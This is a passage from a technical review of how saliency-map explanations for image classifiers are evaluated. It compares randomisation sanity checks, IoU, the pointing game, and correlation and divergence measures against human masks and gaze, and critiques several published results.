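Scores after randomisation are easier to judge if researchers first measure how unrelated maps score. Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 images to random noise, and the average score was within 0.002 of zero on all four measures. Pairs of noise maps also scored about zero, except for a HOG correlation of 0.078 for uniform noise.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, did the same before testing five explanation methods on networks that play video games. They adjusted the patch sizes used by SSIM and HOG and scored 100 pairs of random maps:

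| Random maps | Spearman | SSIM | HOG correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.0087 | 0.0136 | 0.0096 |
| Normal | 0.0093 | 0.0374 | 0.0087 |

The Spearman scores are slightly positive because Huber and colleagues count maps that differ only in sign as similar. They also compare each map with an inverted copy and keep the higher score, which for Spearman correlation means taking the absolute value. For unrelated maps of 84 × 84 pixels, the usual size for these networks, the absolute value averages about 0.0095.

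Calibration with pure noise did not reveal a problem that appeared in the test. After randomisation, LIME's maps had low Spearman and SSIM scores but a very high HOG correlation. Huber and colleagues think this is probably because all LIME maps of one game screen use the same super-pixels. HOG responds to edges, and the edges between super-pixels stay in place even when every super-pixel gets a new value.

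A better baseline would keep the patches and give them random values. Sundararajan and Taly's 0.424 is such a baseline for integrated gradients, because it keeps the image and randomises only the network's contribution.

The test was also useful in the Atari study. It showed that maps from the Noise Sensitivity method depended little on the network's output layer. This method blurs parts of the screen and adds up the changes in the network's outputs for all possible actions. When Huber and colleagues counted only the change for the action that the network had chosen, the maps depended much more on that layer.

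### Pass marks, repairs and recent results

The original test doesn't specify how much a map must change to pass. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (Sriram and Conati, 2023) proposes counting a map as changed if its SSIM with the original map falls below 0.99. The threshold comes from research in which people rated image quality, where 0.99 or more meant "excellent". This suits a yes-or-no test, though almost any noise would be enough for a map to count as changed.

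The criterion for a whole dataset is more lenient than it looks, because it averages 1 − SSIM over layers and images and requires an average of only 0.01. If randomising one of 20 layers lowered the SSIM to 0.5 and randomising any other layer had no effect, the average would be 0.025, and the method would pass.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) defends the idea behind the test but accepts that the order of the layers and the choice of similarity measure can distort it. It proposes two repairs. Smooth MPRT (MPRT stands for model parameter randomisation test) reduces the effect of noise by sampling. Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure and asks how much more complex the maps become when the whole network is random. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which applies it to satellite images, gives the formula

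$$\Psi=\frac{\xi(E_{\text{random}})-\xi(E_{\text{trained}})}{\xi(E_{\text{trained}})}$$

where E is a saliency map and ξ its complexity. A method that always draws noise would score about 0, because its maps are equally complex both times, so it gets no credit for being noisy. But maps can also become simpler. If ξ is the entropy of a map's histogram, a map that goes blank scores −1, the worst possible result, even though it has changed a great deal.

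Papers differ in how they score saliency maps that are constant or nearly constant. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found that LIME and KernelSHAP produced constant maps on a fully randomised ResNet-50, because the output no longer depended on the super-pixels. It set their similarity to 0, which counts as complete change. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) got nearly constant maps from one of its driving networks and left the rank correlation undefined. Setting the similarity to 0 seems reasonable when the network's output really doesn't depend on its input.

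*Mechanism Parity* reports that the rank correlation for another network, used for steering, fell from 1.00 to 0.56 at full randomisation, with a low of 0.44 partway through. It concludes that the maps depend substantially on the trained weights and attributes the remaining correlation to the layout of the input. Without a baseline, 0.56 is hard to interpret. It might be the lowest score any map of these road scenes could get, or much of the map might never have depended on the weights.

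*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining weather and climate models, checks more directly whether a saliency method is mostly copying its input. It randomises the weights with five different seeds and compares the maps of the trained and random networks with each other and with the input. If a method were mostly copying its input, both kinds of map would resemble it. For integrated gradients, the similarity in spatial pattern between the maps and the input was almost zero, both for a forecast of Hurricane Laura and for 100 other predictions.

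## Comparisons with human annotation, gaze and judgement

When one of the two maps comes from people, the right measure depends largely on how the map was recorded. An outline drawn round an object gives a mask, in which every pixel inside the outline counts equally. A gaze map is graded, because it records how long or how often people looked at each place.

### Masks and graded maps

IoU is the usual choice when the reference is a drawn mask, because gradation in the saliency map counts as error under both RMSE and cosine similarity. Suppose an object covers 20 per cent of an image, and four saliency maps are zero outside the object unless stated otherwise. For IoU, each map's mask contains every pixel above zero.

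| Saliency map | RMSE | Cosine | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value 1 on the whole object | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Values spread evenly between 0 and 1 on the object | 0.258 | 0.866 | 1 |
| Value 1 on the object and on a patch outside it, a third of its size | 0.258 | 0.866 | 0.75 |
| Value 1 on half of the object | 0.316 | 0.707 | 0.5 |

RMSE and cosine similarity give the graded map exactly the same score as the map with an extra patch in the wrong place, and only IoU distinguishes them. A drawn mask doesn't show which parts of the object matter most, so there is no reason to give the graded map a lower score.

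The gradation in a gaze map shows how much people looked at each part of an image. If everyone looked at a bird's head and only a few people looked at its tail, a threshold would either treat the two as equal or drop the tail. Studies of gaze therefore mostly use correlations, distances and measures designed for probability distributions. RMSE can also be used, but looking time and saliency values have no common unit, so the result depends on how the researcher rescales them. According to *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Kang and colleagues studied how safe streets look to people, comparing whole heatmaps with a squared-error loss and a learned measure of perceptual similarity. They also used cosine similarity to check whether people and networks focused on the same objects in the street.

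### The pointing game and Saliency-Bench

The pointing game is a simpler way to compare a graded map with a mask. An image counts as a hit if the brightest pixel of its saliency map falls inside the annotated region, and the score is the share of images that are hits. The method needs no threshold and doesn't depend on the map's scale, but it uses only the position of the brightest pixel. A map with its brightest pixel on a dog and noise everywhere else therefore scores as well as a map that covers the dog neatly. The chance level is the share of the image that the region covers, so hits are easier to get on large objects.

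In *Saliency-Bench*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used both the pointing game and mean IoU on eight datasets of annotated images. The tasks range from telling men from women to finding prohibited items in security X-rays. For some datasets, people marked the regions that justify the label, while for others, such as the one on pet breeds, the reference is the outline of the animal. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG-19 on each dataset and applied six explanation methods. They also ran an insertion test, revealing pixels in order of importance as Rabbi and colleagues did, but on a blank background.

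On the gender dataset, the results for ResNet-18 were:

| Explanation method | Mean IoU | Pointing game | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.344 | 0.214 | 0.363 |
| RISE | 0.342 | 0.331 | 0.845 |
| Input × gradient | 0.340 | 0.291 | 0.401 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.142 | 0.291 | 0.663 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.130 | 0.308 | 0.688 |
| Occlusion | 0.130 | 0.262 | 0.679 |

Integrated gradients has the best mean IoU but the worst score on both of the other tests, so a comparison using only IoU would rank it first.

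The two alignment measures, pointing score and IoU, often rank the six methods similarly. Their rank correlation, calculated here from the published ResNet-18 scores, is between 0.66 and 0.83 on five of the eight datasets. But it is 0.14 on the security X-rays, −0.03 on the gender dataset and −0.66 on a dataset of natural and urban scenes, where Grad-CAM has the best pointing score and the second-worst IoU. Integrated gradients accounts for much of the disagreement. It has the lowest pointing score on six of the eight datasets but never ranks below fourth by IoU. Its maps tend to be grainy, so a single stray pixel can easily be the brightest even when most of the high values lie on the object.

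Zhang and colleagues also correlated the measures with each other within each explanation method. For ResNet-18, the correlation between IoU and the pointing game ranged from 0.09 for input × gradient to 0.85 for integrated gradients. So two measures can correlate strongly within one method and still rank that method differently against others.

On the security X-rays, Grad-CAM's brightest pixel falls inside the inspectors' boxes 70 per cent of the time, a high pointing score, but its mean IoU is only 0.12. A broad blob centred on a small item could produce this result, because the difference in size limits the IoU.

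The dataset of everyday objects shows the reverse, with a mean IoU of 0.50 for Grad-CAM and a pointing score of 0.22, which is harder to explain. Given that IoU, a pixel picked at random from the saliency map's mask would land on the object at least half the time, on average. The brightest pixel is always in that mask, so it would have to land on the object much less often than a random pixel from the mask. That would be strange for such a smooth map, so one of the two figures may be wrong.

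### Tests where the answer is known

A correct map can score badly against human annotation if the network relies on something unexpected, like the water around a boat. To avoid this problem, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, built images in which they could control what the network relies on. (They use the name "pointing game" more loosely, for any test of whether a map finds the expected region.)

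Each image has 64 × 64 pixels and a black background, with up to three white objects in random places: a letter A or B, a 10 × 10 box and a 4 × 4 box. One simple rule sets the label to 1 if the large box is present. One complex rule requires both boxes. Another makes the label depend on the small box if the large box is present, and on the letter otherwise. The networks were nearly always right on new images of every combination of objects, which is good evidence that they had learned the rules.

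Kim and colleagues compared each saliency map with the primary objects, which determine the label, and the secondary objects, which don't. They blurred each map and kept as many pixels as the primary objects contain. The average IoU with the primary objects was above 0.5 for most explanation methods under the two simple rules, but below 0.5 for every method under the five complex rules.

The researchers could tell from IoU that the maps had become worse, but not where the importance had gone, because IoU with the secondary objects stayed low under both kinds of rule. They therefore also computed the share of a map's total importance that falls on each object. Under the complex rules, the share on the secondary objects rose, and for some methods it was about as large as the share on the primary objects.

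They illustrate the difference with a map that has the value 1 on a primary object, 0.8 on a secondary object and 0.001 elsewhere. The primary object has 247 pixels, so the mask contains exactly those pixels. The primary IoU is 1 and the secondary IoU is 0, even though the secondary object has 24 per cent of the total importance. That share implies that the secondary object has about 100 pixels. If so, comparing the map with a mask of the primary object would give a cosine similarity of 0.89 and an RMSE of 0.125, so both measures are affected by the secondary object.

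The secondary IoU would not reliably show that the map highlights the wrong object, even if the map highlighted that object more strongly. The mask always has 247 pixels, so its IoU with a 100-pixel object cannot exceed 100/247, or 0.40. Even a map that highlighted only the secondary object would therefore score below the study's match threshold of 0.5.

Under the simple rules, the share of importance on the relevant object fell as more irrelevant objects appeared in the image, although the rule hadn't changed. IoU did not reveal this problem because it hardly varied with the number of objects.

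However, shares are sensitive to a faint background. If the background in the example were 0.1 instead of 0.001, the primary object's share would fall from 75 to 35 per cent, below the 50 per cent that Kim and colleagues count as a success. The primary IoU would still be 1. Reporting both the share and the IoU would show whether the map picks out the right object and how much importance lies elsewhere.

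These images are much simpler than photographs. When the researchers replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the lowest shares on the primary objects fell further. Under the complex rules, even a perfect map might place some importance on the letter, because a network may need to process the letter before it can discard it.

### Gaze on birds, chest X-rays and faces

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* compares saliency maps with human gaze in three settings. Twenty-five people without expertise in birds looked at photographs to tell species apart. One radiologist read 1,083 chest X-rays. Twenty people looked freely at 120 faces for three seconds each. The saliency maps came from a ResNet-50, a vision transformer (which processes an image as a set of patches that exchange information) and a Vision Mamba network (which scans the patches in sequence). None of the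 networks was trained on gaze data.

Besides Pearson correlation, the study uses two measures for maps scaled to unit sum. Jensen-Shannon similarity measures how far each map diverges, as a probability distribution, from the average of the two. Chi-square similarity is

$$\text{CSS}(P,Q)=1-\sum_i\frac{(p_i-q_i)^2}{p_i+q_i}$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the scaled values at pixel i. It is 1 for identical maps and −1 for maps that don't overlap at all. These are some of the results on test images:

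| Images | Network and method | Chi-square | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Birds | Transformer, relevance propagation | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Birds | Mamba, relevance propagation | −0.36 | 0.13 |
| Faces | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Faces | Transformer, relevance propagation | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Faces | Mamba, relevance propagation | −0.28 | −0.11 |
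| X-rays | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| X-rays | Transformer, relevance propagation | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| X-rays | Transformer with frozen layers, same method | 0.56 | −0.04 |
| X-rays | Mamba, relevance propagation | 0.87 | −0.01 |

For birds and faces, both measures rank the three networks in the same order. For X-rays, Mamba has by far the highest chi-square similarity to the radiologist's gaze but no correlation with it. The paper concludes that Mamba finds the right region but distributes importance within it differently from the radiologist.

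This reading doesn't follow from the algebra unless the "region" is nearly the whole image. For example, two maps could be zero outside a shared region and have unrelated patterns inside it, with half of each map's pixels there twice as bright as the other half.

| Share of the image in the region | Chi-square | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.889 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.889 | 0.82 |
| 100% | 0.889 | 0 |

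If both maps highlighted the same small region, the contrast with its surroundings would produce a high correlation. We would expect a chi-square similarity of 0.87 with a correlation near zero from two diffuse, unrelated maps. Scoring a uniform map against the radiologist's gaze would be a simple check. If it also scored about 0.87, we could learn little from Mamba's result about which image regions the network uses.

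The choice of measure also affects a conclusion about training. For X-rays, the study describes freezing most of the transformer's layers as an improvement because Jensen-Shannon similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.65. Chi-square similarity also rose, but the correlation fell from 0.16 to −0.04. The frozen network was less accurate, at 74 per cent compared with 81 per cent.

The Jensen-Shannon scores also call for some caution. Under the paper's formula, a chi-square similarity of 0.874 implies a Jensen-Shannon similarity of at least 0.937, but the paper reports 0.821 for Mamba. The published numbers would fit if the software had used natural logarithms and taken the square root of the divergence. That wouldn't change the ranking of individual pairs, but the scores would not be comparable with scores from a study that followed the formula.

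### Sparse maps, misses and false alarms

Bylinskii and colleagues' study of gaze prediction covers eight measures, including Pearson correlation, earth mover's distance and the sum of minima, but not RMSE, cosine similarity or IoU. They used 300 photographs, each viewed for two seconds by 39 people.

Four of the eight measures compare the map with the exact points where people looked, so they don't need a blurred gaze map. One of them, normalised scanpath saliency, subtracts the map's mean, divides by its standard deviation and averages the result over those points. A score of 1 means that the map's values at those points are, on average, one standard deviation above its mean. This measure behaves much like Pearson correlation.

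The researchers scored several simple predictions to see which kinds of prediction score well on each measure. These included a single observer's gaze as a prediction of everyone else's, the same central blob for every photograph, the gaze map of a different photograph, and a uniform map.

| Prediction | Sum of minima | Pearson | Normalised scanpath saliency | KL divergence (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
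| One observer | 0.38 | 0.53 | 1.65 | 6.19 |
| Central blob | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 1.24 |
| Gaze on another photograph | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 6.12 |
| Uniform map | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 2.09 |

As a prediction of where other people look, one person's gaze scores better than a central blob on Pearson correlation but worse on the sum of minima and Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, because it is sparse and misses many places where others looked. KL divergence is the sum of $q_i\log(q_i/p_i)$, where q is the gaze map and p the prediction, so it becomes very large if the prediction is close to zero anywhere people looked. When Bylinskii and colleagues deleted a random quarter of the above-average pixels from a perfect prediction, its KL divergence became worse than that of a uniform map.

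False alarms matter much less to some measures. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) depends only on the order of the pixels, and faint highlights in the wrong places hardly affect it. The sum of minima also tolerates false alarms better than misses, while Pearson correlation treats the two symmetrically. The paper therefore recommends different measures for different purposes:

| Purpose | Recommended measures |
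|---|---|
| A general benchmark of gaze prediction | Pearson correlation or normalised scanpath saliency |
| Maps that represent probabilities | KL divergence or information gain (improvement over a central blob) |
| Finding targets, where a miss is costly | AUC, KL divergence or information gain |
| Cropping or compressing images | Normalised scanpath saliency or the sum of minima |

The case for Pearson correlation also applies fairly well to explanation maps, because it doesn't require the maps to be probabilities. KL divergence is much riskier. A zero in a probabilistic gaze map means that nobody will look there, but a zero in a Grad-CAM map may only mean that the ReLU removed a negative value. Because KL divergence treats both as impossible, a Grad-CAM map could score very badly for pixels that the ReLU set to zero. Distinguishing misses from false alarms also requires a reference map.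 If a researcher compares Grad-CAM with LIME and trusts neither, a pixel that only one of them highlights could be either kind of error.

The most useful idea to borrow may be the baseline that uses the gaze map from another photograph. People tend to look at the centre, so this map has a correlation of 0.20 with the correct one even though it contains no information about the image. Explanation maps of photographs with a central object probably resemble each other for the same reason. Scoring each saliency map against the annotation of a different image would measure this effect directly and give a more realistic chance level than shuffling pixels.

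### Which measure matches people's judgement

A mathematically sensible measure can still disagree with human judgement. Bylinskii and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and colleagues (2015), who showed people pairs of predicted gaze maps and asked which was closer to the true one. Li and colleagues used the choices to rank the prediction models, then compared this ranking with those from nine measures. Normalised scanpath saliency, Pearson correlation and the sum of minima came closest to the human ranking, while KL divergence and earth mover's distance were furthest from it.

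The result for earth mover's distance is surprising because it accounts for how far apart two hot spots are. People apparently paid attention to the brightest places, how compact they were, and whether the number of bright regions was right. Those criteria would count against a blob placed between the true hot spots, which earth mover's distance tends to favour.

Agreement with viewers' judgements isn't always desirable, though. Faint values are hard to see in a heatmap, and contrast strongly affects how similar two maps look. If faint values matter for the task, a measure that includes them may correctly give a different result from viewers' judgements.

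Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, studied what people conclude from a saliency map instead of asking them to rate similarity. They propose that people first assume the network will classify an image as they would. When people see a saliency map, they compare it with the region they would have pointed to for each possible label, and shift their prediction of the network's answer towards the label whose region matches better.

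They tested this on 89 images, of which a ResNet-50 network had classified 30 correctly and 59 wrongly. Participants saw an image with two possible labels and guessed which one the network had chosen. One group saw only the image, and another also saw a saliency map. In a separate experiment, other participants drew round the parts of each image that mattered for a given label, and the researchers averaged the drawings into one map per label. The model then predicts the answers of the group that saw saliency maps:

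$$P(c\mid e)\;\propto\;P(c)\,\exp\!\big[-\lambda\,\big(1-\cos(e,h_c)\big)\big]$$

Here P(c) is the share of people who chose label c without a saliency map, e is the saliency map, $h_c$ is the average drawing for label c, and λ sets how strongly similarity affects the answer. The paper calls the similarity "Sloman similarity", after the psychologist who proposed it, but the formula is ordinary cosine similarity.

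Suppose 30 per cent of people would choose "quill" over "toaster" without a saliency map. The map has a cosine of 0.8 with the drawing for "quill" and 0.4 with the one for "toaster", and λ is 5. The difference of 0.4 multiplies the odds of "quill" by exp(5 × 0.4), or about 7.4, so the predicted share rises to 76 per cent. Because only the difference between the cosines matters, a broad background that raised both by the same amount would not change the prediction. The high chance level of cosine similarity is therefore less of a problem here than in most comparisons.

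Across the images, the model's predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with participants' answers. Yang and colleagues also tried replacing cosine similarity with the L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences between the maps), but this version predicted the answers less well.

That result is some evidence that people respond more to the pattern of a saliency map than to its absolute values. It is also weak evidence against RMSE, which, like the L1 distance, is sensitive to scale. But the study didn't test RMSE, IoU or Pearson correlation, and rescaling the maps to a common norm might have removed much of the L1 distance's disadvantage. The figure of 0.86 also reflects more than cosine similarity, because the model uses the answers people gave without a saliency map as well.

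If the theory is right, a saliency map's similarity to a human drawing predicts what people will believe about the network, whether or not the map is correct. For example, a map that closely matches the region people draw for "toaster" would lead them to think the network chose "toaster", even if it chose "quill".
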